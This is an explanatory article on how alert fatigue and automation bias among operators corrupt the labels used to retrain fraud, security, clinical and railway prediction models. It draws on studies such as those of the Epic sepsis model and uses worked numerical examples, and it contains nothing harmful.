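# Alert fatigue, automation bias and feedback loops in models retrained on operator-labelled alerts

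## How alerts, operators and retraining form a loop

Hospitals, banks, network security teams and railways run predictive models over far more cases than their staff could examine by hand. The model scores each case, and when a score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert to an operator, who may be a nurse, fraud investigator, security analyst or maintenance engineer. The operator reviews the case, decides whether the event is real, and acts. Most organisations record these decisions and eventually use the records to train the next version of the model.

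That last step closes a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's output changes the data that people later use to train or judge the model. Operators see the alert before they record a verdict, so the alert may influence the verdict. Tired operators may dismiss real events, and trusting ones may confirm events that never happened. Either mistake can enter the training data, where it looks like any other example.

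### One case, from score to retraining

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, gives an unusually complete description of the loop. It explains how a card fraud detection system works day to day, based on the one their industrial partner uses.

Someone pays online with a card. Automatic rules check things like the card's status and spending limit and refuse the plainly fraudulent requests; the rest go through. The system then adds context, such as the cardholder's average spending and the location of the last purchases, and a trained classifier turns all of it into a score, the estimated probability of fraud. Investigators have time for only a few alerts a day, so in the formal model they receive the k highest-scoring transactions, where k is the number they can check. (A daily quota is really a threshold that moves with the day's traffic.)

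An investigator opens the alert in a case-management tool, which displays the score beside the payment details. The investigator then phones the cardholder and records "fraudulent" or "genuine". If the payment was fraudulent, the investigator blocks the card and usually checks its other recent transactions too. The verdict becomes an operator label when it returns to the system as training data.

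Most card transactions never reach an investigator. Some cardholders spot a fraud on their statement and dispute it, which can take weeks. After perhaps a month without a dispute, the system records the transaction as genuine by default. A fraud that both the model and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training set labelled as genuine. The company updates the classifier at the end of each day, and the new version scores the next day's payments.

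Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simplify the labelling delay to a constant δ days. The new training data on day t then consist of the investigators' verdicts on cards with an alert that day, plus the labels for all transactions from day t − δ. Every label less than δ days old therefore comes from a card the model flagged. As a result, the model has more influence over the selection of recent evidence, including evidence about new kinds of fraud, than over the selection of older evidence.

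### Measuring the alerts

A made-up example illustrates the usual accuracy measures. A system scores 10,000 cases a month, of which 200 are real events. An event is real if it was present or coming, regardless of what anyone recorded. The model flags 70% of the real events and 5% of the other cases.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No event | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
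| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Recall, the share of real events that the model flags, is 140 out of 200, or 70%. The false positive rate, the share of cases without the event that it flags, is 490 out of 9,800, or 5%. Precision, the share of alerts that are real events, is 140 out of 630, or 22%. Operators reviewing the month's alerts will see seven false ones for every two real ones.

Newcomers often find it odd that a false positive rate of 5% can go with a queue that is 78% false. The two figures have different denominators, and non-events outnumber events 49 to 1. In general, writing prevalence for the share of all cases that are real events:

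precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

If the number of real events in the month fell from 200 to 20 while the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, the model would raise 14 true alerts and 499 false ones, and precision would drop below 3%.

Something like this happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where a model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked the number of flagged patients per real case (1 divided by precision). Its monthly median was 19 in the first year. It rose to 136 when the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but was only 22 among the original group.

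Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is of little use here because a system that never raised an alert would score 98%, higher than the example model's 94.5%.

The last common measure is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random real event above a random non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the threshold, but it does not measure how many alerts operators receive. The same model, with the same AUC, can send 100 alerts a month or 3,000, depending on the threshold. For this reason, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues prefer to count the frauds found among the cases that investigators have time to check.

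### Where the labels come from

Calculating any of these measures requires knowing the true state. In practice, the organisation relies on labels, which come from the operator's verdict, the later outcome or an independent check.

In security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for intrusions, automated alert triage has traditionally meant learning from analysts' earlier decisions, according to *CORTEX* (2025). *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a large working example at Microsoft. Customers' analysts grade incidents (groups of related alerts) as true positives, false positives or "benign positives", meaning informational. Microsoft retrains the triage model weekly on those grades and drops incidents that nobody graded. The product also shows analysts a suggested grade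 when the model is confident enough, which is the case for about 41% of incidents. An analyst can therefore see the model's suggestion before recording a grade that is used to train the next model.

Freitas and Gharib call the grades ground truth, which seems too generous. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) are more careful in *REFINE*. They built a language-model agent that closes harmless security alerts on its own, and they updated its instructions using analysts' decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. They note that these labels reflect one company's priorities and appetite for risk, not a universal truth. The agent reached 100% recall on the alerts used to develop it, which means it escalated everything the analysts had escalated. If the analysts had dismissed a genuine intrusion, the agent could dismiss it too without lowering its recall.

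Money-laundering detection depends on staff judgment even more, because courts confirm so few cases. Goldar, Sandve and Jullum (2026), in *Beyond Defensive Reporting*, trained models on claims at the Norwegian insurer Fremtind. Their laundering class holds 148 claims that the insurer both refused to pay and reported to the authorities as suspicious. Nobody investigated the roughly 2.5 million claims in the "legitimate" class. *AMLgentex* (2025) points out that labels based on such reports are hard to verify because regulators give so little feedback.

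Card-fraud verdicts are more reliable because the investigator asks the cardholder, who should know whether the transaction was genuine. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes newer systems that skip the investigator for very high scores and ask the cardholder directly, for instance by text message.

The second source of labels is the later outcome. Card systems use disputes, and hospital models that predict death or deterioration mostly learn from what happened to the patient. This doesn't require anyone to have judged the alert correctly, but the outcome arrives late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the wait at days or weeks in card fraud and at months or years in some clinical settings.

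The bigger difficulty is that operators act on alerts, and their actions change outcomes. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has run an early-warning model called CHARTwatch on its medical wards since October 2020. Suppose it flags a patient who is about to deteriorate, a doctor steps in, and the patient recovers. The hospital's database now holds an alert with no deterioration after it, as it would for a false alert. A wrong prediction can also end up looking correct. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intensive-care model that wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill. The clinicians move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct. Both cases produce contaminated labels, meaning labels that would have been different if the model had not issued its prediction.

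Medical outcomes reflect human judgment even when no model is in use. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses prediction targets such as the time of the first antibiotic, which depends on when a clinician suspected infection as well as on the patient's condition.

The third source is an independent check, which takes the most work. Yang and colleagues sketch a strict version for surgical patients. Reviewers see only the information available at a given hour, without the model's output or the patient's outcome, and the files include patients with and without later complications. Few organisations could review every case this way, so they normally check a sample. Chen and colleagues propose a lighter check for security, in which people review a sample of the alerts that the agent closed by itself, and a single missed threat triggers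 a new round of updating.

Belgium's national railway has experts check some of the labels its technicians record. Its model suggests which part of a train caused a breakdown, and technicians record the cause after examining the train in the workshop. *Augmenting train maintenance technicians with automated incident diagnostic suggestions* (Tod, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2024) reports that designated experts settle the cause whenever the model and the technician disagree, to build up better data for retraining. A physical inspection is strong evidence, but if a technician goes along with a wrong suggestion, this procedure doesn't send the case to an expert. Tod and colleagues ask how to keep technicians from trusting the system blindly.

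### Two ways for a verdict to go wrong

Alert fatigue is a decline in operators' response to alerts after they have received many, especially false or repeated ones. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) attributes it among security analysts to alert volume, frequent false alarms and time pressure together. Fatigue affects the loop at the review step, when operators dismiss real events or never open the alerts. If the system then records these cases as false, the next model learns to give similar cases lower scores.

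Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. It also affects labelling, but in the opposite direction from alert fatigue. Operators record false alerts as real, and the next model learns to score similar cases higher. An operator who relies on the system also takes the absence of an alert as a sign that there is no event, and so has less reason to search the 9,370 cases without an alert, which include the 60 missed events.

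Alert fatigue and automation bias can coexist in one team, and because false alerts are so common, even a little deference to the model produces many wrong labels. Suppose, for illustration, that operators in the example wrongly dismiss one true alert in ten and wrongly confirm one false alert in ten. They would store 14 real events as false and 49 non-events as real. Of the 175 alerts labelled "real" that month, 28% would be wrong.

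### Update the model or leave it alone

An organisation that never retrains, to avoid these problems, is left with a model that goes out of date. Fraudsters change their methods, customers change their habits, and trains get new on-board software that reports different fault codes. Chen and colleagues mention a sign of attack that analysts rightly escalated until the company blocked it at the network's edge, after which the sign was harmless. Adam and colleagues argue that in hospitals a model that is never updated is often not a long-term option, because patients, disease definitions and best practice all change.

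Updating a model carries its own risk, error amplification, in which the model's errors grow over successive updates because earlier errors were stored as labels. At the extreme, the model predicts its own past output instead of the event. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early simulation on intensive-care data in which the false positive rate kept climbing with each update if clinicians adopted every prediction. This is a worst case, and how often real operators reject predictions has to be measured.

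Leaving the model fixed does not avoid the loop either, because the organisation still has to judge whether the model is out of date, and it will probably use the same labels to do so. Davis and colleagues faced a similar problem with a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts hospital readmission. In the last year of their data, readmissions may have begun to fall below the predicted number. The hospital could have got better at preventing them, or the model could have been drifting out of date, and the ratio of actual to predicted readmissions is not enough to determine which.

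The usual checks before release can miss errors that the feedback loop amplifies. Microsoft compares each new triage model with its predecessor, but it measures both against analysts' grades, so an error that the analysts have picked up from the model would pass unnoticed. Hospitals often begin with a silent deployment, running the model on live cases and recording its output without showing it to anyone. This gives a clean measure of initial accuracy but cannot reveal error amplification, since nobody has yet acted on an alert.

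St. Michael's Hospital has faced a decision about retraining CHARTwatch. To inform it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts with clinician surveys and chart review, and estimated how often an alert had prevented a deterioration. They then simulated how retraining on the resulting outcomes would affect the model, and reported the work in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*.

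## Setting the alert volume: how false alarms reduce operators' responses

In safety-related work, organisations usually set the alert threshold low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach. Designers want to miss as few critical events as possible, so the system raises an alert at the slightest deviation from normal, and most alerts are false.

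The example system sends 630 alerts a month, 140 of them real. At ten minutes each, operators need 105 hours to review them all. Suppose they have 70 hours, enough for 420 alerts, and close the remaining third unread as false. If they skip alerts without regard to the score, about 47 of the 210 unread alerts are real events. The model's recall is still 70%, but operators examine only 93 of the month's 200 real events, and the 47 they skip go into the training data labelled false.

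Operators in this example miss alerts only because they run out of time, not because they are tired or have lost trust in the system. Studies of alert fatigue also examine whether a heavy load of alerts, especially false ones, makes operators respond less to the alerts they do have time to review.

### Overload, desensitisation and lost trust

One explanation is that operators are overloaded, because sorting useful alerts from useless ones uses up their limited time and attention. If so, responses should fall when alerts arrive faster or cases become more complicated, and recover when the load drops, even if the proportion of false alerts stays the same.

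People become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times and stop noticing it. Responses to a new alert should therefore be strongest in the first weeks and weaken later, even if its volume and precision stay constant. Changing how the alert looks might help for a while.

In the "cry wolf" effect, operators learn from experience that most alerts are false, so they stop trusting the system and respond more slowly or not at all. Their responsiveness should therefore depend on precision, the share of alerts that are true. Even a system that sent only two alerts a day would lose its operators' attention if nearly all its alerts were false.

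In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested overload and desensitisation as explanations for alert fatigue, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

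Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower in relative terms for each additional reminder they received per visit (14% instead of 20%, for example). It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference, so if overload was the cause, it came from the number of reminders within a visit.

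To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked responses to six newly introduced reminders. Responses peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and they also cite an earlier trial in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so desensitisation may matter for some kinds of alert.

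The result on repeats is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues treat it as evidence of overload, because clinicians must spend effort dismissing repeats. But they also regard most repeats as equivalent to false alarms, and clinicians who had learned to distrust them would behave in the same way. The study compares different clinicians rather than the same clinician on busy and quiet days, so differences between their patients may explain some of the pattern. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit overload well. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference explains this, such as having patients who take many drugs.

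### When ignoring an alert is reasonable

Laboratory experiments can vary precision directly. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students other tasks to do while alerts arrived. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alerts were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alerts they expected to be true. The rest responded to either every alert or none.

Matching is a strange strategy for someone who can't tell true alerts from false ones. If 25 of 100 alerts are true, a student who answers 25 at random makes about 62 correct decisions, while one who ignores every alert makes 75.

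*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. The alert system always had a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 40%, but the experimenters varied how often faults occurred, which changed its precision from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alerts. Of the 35 participants whose alerts had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. Manzey and colleagues call this rational because the scoring penalised missed faults and needless responses equally.

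In the second experiment participants could check an alert against the plant's raw data, which took about eight seconds away from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alerts were false, participants checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98%. Nearly doubling the checking time changed little. But when the experimenters added a third task, participants at 10% precision went back to ignoring most alerts. Lost trust and overload seem to work together: false alerts do the most damage when operators can't check them or are too busy to. (An eight-second check is a long way from a ten-minute review, and these students did not have to come back the next day.)

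Results from other experiments differ on how closely people's responses follow the precision of alerts. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds, and some earlier driving simulations found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

Outside the laboratory, whether an alert deserves a response depends on costs. In the worked example, operators review 4.5 alerts for each real event, so finding one takes 45 minutes. If real events became ten times rarer and precision fell below 3%, it would take about six hours. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* gives a rule for an analyst who must either escalate an alert or close it. Writing C_FP for the cost of a needless escalation and C_FN for the cost of a missed attack, the analyst should escalate when

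probability that the alert is real ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, escalating is the better choice when an alert has more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance of being a real attack. An operator would then be wrong to close a typical alert from a queue with 22% precision, but right to close one from a queue with 3% precision.

However, skipping an alert may affect the operator and the organisation differently. A nurse who skips one saves time immediately, while the harm from a missed deterioration falls on the patient. Skipping can therefore be reasonable for the nurse but bad for the hospital. In that case, raising precision or making alerts quicker to check is likely to help more than telling staff to pay more attention.

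### Security analysts

Security teams often work at much lower precision than the laboratory participants did. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. They describe analysts coping by skimming for high severity scores or writing rules that suppress whole classes of alert.

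*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alerts affect analysts' decisions. The analysis covered 51 participants, recruited mainly at a university, who judged alerts about users appearing to log in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. Half of one group's alerts were false, compared with 86% of the other's. The second group took about 40% longer, and a median of 33% of the alerts it escalated were real attacks, compared with 80% for the first group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of true alerts they escalated, with medians of 86% and 83%.

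Most of the drop from 80% to 33% can be explained by the larger share of false alerts rather than by worse judgement. The first group's medians imply that its participants escalated about a fifth of false alerts. Someone with the same habits, facing 43 false alerts and seven true ones, would escalate about nine false and six true, so only 39% of the escalations would be real. The average share of correct decisions was nearly identical in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. The experiment gives good evidence that false alerts take up time, but little evidence that they make people dismiss real attacks. It lasted under an hour, so it could hardly have detected fatigue that builds up over weeks. An earlier experiment on malicious emails found a loss of detection only when 99% of messages were harmless.

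There is little evidence from working analysts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European centre six cases built from the centre's real alerts. The analysts' verdicts were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The study did not vary the number of alerts, so it can't show fatigue. Moosmann and colleagues also cite a 2019 study that argued false positives have no significant effect on how security centres operate, so the size of the problem is also disputed.

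### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example of a heavy alert load comes from hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Its AUC was 0.63 and its precision was 12%, meaning that about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

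The paper describes this as a large burden of alert fatigue. It measured that burden, but these figures don't show whether Michigan's clinicians became less likely to respond.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the gap to a disagreement over when sepsis begins, and said Epic's definition relied on billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs elsewhere ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

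All of these findings concern the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old one. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

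The new model is clearly better, but it can still produce a great many alerts. At that threshold, hospitals would flag between four and eight patients for each one who developed sepsis. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so if each score above the threshold set off an alert, staff would have to manage 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. Anyone comparing published alert burdens needs to know whether they are counts of patients or of alerts.

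### Measuring fatigue from logs

Most alert systems record enough data to check for operator fatigue. The simplest measure is the response rate, the share of alerts that an operator opens and decides on. Ndichu and colleagues define an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision. Software that closes unread alerts as false makes them look as if someone had decided on them, so they need a separate status, such as "closed unread".

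Time to response covers two measurements: how long an operator takes to start responding and how long they take to finish. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used logs from a simulated formaldehyde plant operated by 92 participants. In one scenario, it measured how long participants took to switch a valve to manual control after a fault began and, separately, how long they took to make their last adjustment. An alert log can supply similar measurements. A long wait before an operator opens an alert suggests a backlog, while a verdict four seconds after opening, on a case that takes ten minutes to check, suggests that the operator didn't check it.

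Bulk dismissals are also easy to find, but they can be justified. In one of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, a scheduled security scan set off 15 alerts. An analyst who recognised the scan could sensibly close all 15 together.

The most direct measure of fatigue is how an operator's response rate changes with the number of recent alerts. For each alert, the auditor counts the operator's other alerts in the previous hour, then compares the operator's response rates after quiet and busy hours. The comparison should use alerts with similar scores, because busy hours may also bring more false alerts. If an operator opens 90% of such alerts after a quiet hour and 60% after a busy one, overload is a likely reason. The auditor can also plot response rates against the number of weeks since an alert type was introduced, to test for desensitisation, and against the share of the operator's recent alerts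 that proved false, to test for lost trust.

Ndichu and colleagues also propose tracking how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift. That requires the true state of each alert, which the log doesn't contain. As evidence of such a fall, they cite practitioners' reports and analysts' own impressions, including those that Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) collected in *99% False Positives*.

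Clicks are a poor record of how staff responded to an alarm. In *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, staff acknowledged or silenced only 19% of 6,571 monitor alarms, but 28% of the alarms were momentary, and many of those probably stopped by themselves. Instead of counting clicks, *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* checks whether staff gave medication within 15 minutes of an alarm or managed the patient's airway within 30. However, this method counts a nurse who examines the patient and rightly does nothing as not having acted. Logs also can't record responses to alarms that never sound, and *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found projects in which teams had deliberately disabled alarms after earlier ones exhausted the nurses.

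Organisations most often quote the override rate, the share of alerts that operators dismiss, but it doesn't measure how well operators separate real events from false alarms. In the worked example, perfect operators would dismiss the 490 false alarms among the 630 alerts, an override rate of 78%. Operators who dismissed 490 alerts at random, without reading them, would have the same rate but would dismiss about 109 of the 140 real events.

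Operators also dismiss alerts for reasons other than fatigue. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about the patient's resuscitation status, which wasn't the priority then. Asking operators to record a reason is of limited help, because many of Moosmann and colleagues' analysts reached the right verdict with the wrong explanation. To separate fatigue from good judgement, someone has to re-examine a sample of dismissed alerts and see whether wrong dismissals become more common as the load rises. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts and could not review them by hand, so some of the fall in acceptance they found may have been good judgement.

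### Ways to reduce the volume

The organisation in the example has to fit 105 hours of review into 70. The most direct way is to raise the threshold until the model sends only the 420 highest-scoring alerts. Suppose one in ten of the 210 lowest-scoring alerts is real. The organisation then misses 21 real events, compared with the 47 it missed by closing a third of the queue at random. Precision rises from 22% to 28%, and recall falls from 70% to just under 60%. Operators were already missing real events by leaving alerts unread, and a higher threshold confines those losses to the lowest-scoring alerts.

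Organisations have to use their own data to find the right threshold. Across the four health systems in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from a score of 14 to 37 out of 100.

On monitors that measure continuously, a short delay before sounding can also prevent many alarms. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but it would also have delayed every other alarm by 30 seconds and hidden any brief episode that mattered.

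Grouping puts alerts that seem to share a cause into one incident. If the 630 alerts came from 420 incidents, and operators could review each incident in ten minutes, they could finish in the available time without dropping any alerts. But one verdict would cover the whole group, so operators can dismiss a real attack along with the harmless alerts in its group. Ndichu and colleagues found that representative studies of grouping methods overwhelmingly used public benchmarks or simulations, so it is unclear how well the methods work in working security centres.

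Suppressing repeats has better support. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings in Ancker and colleagues' data were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder had a 12% chance of accepting a later repeat, compared with 48% for those who had accepted the first. Silencing repeats only after an override would therefore remove many alerts, fairly few of which would have been accepted. In the sepsis study, Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one. It substantially reduced the number of alerts, but precision remained low. Under this rule, a patient who sets off a false alert in the morning and starts to develop sepsis in the afternoon might get no second alert until evening.

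Some hospitals retire whole types of alert. Ancker and colleagues cite one where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. Removing half of all alerts would produce the same fall if pharmacists had always overridden that half, so the fall may not mean that they became more attentive. Removing the alerts still saves time, but pharmacists lose the warning in any rare case where a retired alert would have been right.

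The last option is to keep every alert but sort them into tiers by how likely they are to be real. In an experiment by Bustamante and Bliss (*Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*), participants with graded alerts responded to fewer alerts overall but to more of the true ones, particularly under a high workload. However, a busy team may never open the lowest tier and so miss the real events in it, much as they would under a higher threshold. Tiers also show operators how confident the model is before they look at the case, which could make them quicker to confirm a false alert in the top tier.

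## Measuring deference: when operators confirm wrong alerts

Operators who read every alert carefully would still confirm some false ones, because false alerts often look like real events. Automation bias adds to these mistakes.

Suppose the operators in the example confirm 90% of the true alerts they read and 30% of the false ones. If they had time to read all 630, they would confirm 126 true alerts and 147 false ones, so more than half of their confirmations would be wrong. Anyone calculating precision from their verdicts would get 43% (273 of 630) instead of 22%.

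The 30% is the operators' wrong-confirmation rate, the share of false alerts that they record as real. It includes both deference and ordinary misjudgement. If the same operators would have called 15% of all the false-alert cases real without seeing an alert, deference accounts for only about half of their wrong confirmations. Measuring deference therefore requires comparing the conclusions operators reach when they see the model's output with those they reach when they don't.

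### Errors of commission and omission

An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong output without checking it against other available information, or even when that information contradicts it. An error of omission is missing an event because the system didn't flag it. In the example, operators could make a commission error on each of the 490 false alerts and an omission error on each of the 60 unflagged events. Commission errors leave a verdict in the alert log that someone can re-examine, but omission errors usually leave no trace there because nobody records a verdict on a case that never raised an alert.

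Relying on a system is often sensible. Of the 9,370 cases without an alert, 99.4% are not events, and the team couldn't examine them all. An operator who leaves them alone will miss some events but isn't necessarily biased. Confirming alerts without checking them is hard to defend when 78% of them are false. Reliance is generally justified when the mistakes that checking would prevent don't warrant the time it would take. It becomes automation bias when better evidence is easy to get and the operator follows the system anyway, as when a nurse who already has a patient's chart open passes over clear signs of trouble because there was no alert.

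Complacency is a related problem, in which people stop monitoring a system closely because it usually works. Researchers can detect it even when every output is right, by recording how often operators look at the raw data. Automation bias, by contrast, appears in the decisions operators make when an output is wrong. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and argued that the two overlap heavily, since both involve paying too little attention to other evidence. They found both problems in experts as well as novices.

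### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the instruments never did.

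Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The result for missed events is stronger because it has a control group. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no equivalent baseline for following wrong ones.

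Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both. An organisation therefore can't assume that its operators check a model's output just because they express proper scepticism about it in a survey.

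### Clinicians who see wrong suggestions

Wrong suggestions also mislead specialists working in their own field. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

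These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without a suggestion, so the gap includes both the help radiologists got from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against generalising the figures to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

A more recent mammography study, published in July 2026 by Adnan Taib and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, included unaided readings. In its test set of 60 mammograms, the AI missed 14 cancers and raised 14 false alarms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median recall fell from 71% to 39% (AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). This is a large error of omission, though AI errors were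 far more common in the test set than they should be in a screening programme.

In other settings people are more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice at higher rates. The experiment tested only commission errors.

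How easily people can check the output may explain some of this variation. In their review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even among people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. By contrast, when Manzey and colleagues' students could check an alert in eight seconds, they nearly always made the right decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the bias appears to vary with the interface and with accountability. An organisation therefore can't apply a rate from mammography to its own alerts.

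### Recording a verdict before and after the alert

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies from several fields, focusing on healthcare. They proposed measuring errors of commission by counting how often someone starts with the right answer and changes it after seeing wrong advice. In the medical studies they reviewed, the rate was between 6% and 11%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the same measure with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. After a two-week break, they did so again with an AI system's estimate in view. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of the assisted judgements, the AI was wrong and the expert changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

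Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7% as a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Those judgements could not have produced this type of error, so the rate among the rest must be higher. However, people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers anyway, especially near a cut-off, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the AI.

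An auditor can adapt the method to an alert system. The auditor first collects past cases whose true state independent reviewers have established. They should include unflagged cases as well as alerts, because operators who knew that every case came from the alert queue would already know the model's output. Each operator examines a case with the alert, score and any explanation hidden, and records a verdict, which the software locks. The software then reveals the model's output and the operator records a final verdict. Here are some invented results:

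| Type of case | Cases | Right at first | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alert | 200 | 170 | 34 | 4 | 140 |
| True alert | 100 | 75 | 1 | 16 | 90 |
| Missed event | 50 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 22 |
| No event, no alert | 100 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 97 |

Operators initially rejected 170 of the false alerts but later confirmed 34 (20%) of them. Those 34 changes are less than 8% of all 450 cases. Operators also reversed 9 of their 30 correct verdicts on missed events after learning that the model had raised no alert. A fair audit must also count the changes that improved their verdicts. On true alerts, operators corrected 16 of their 25 mistakes.

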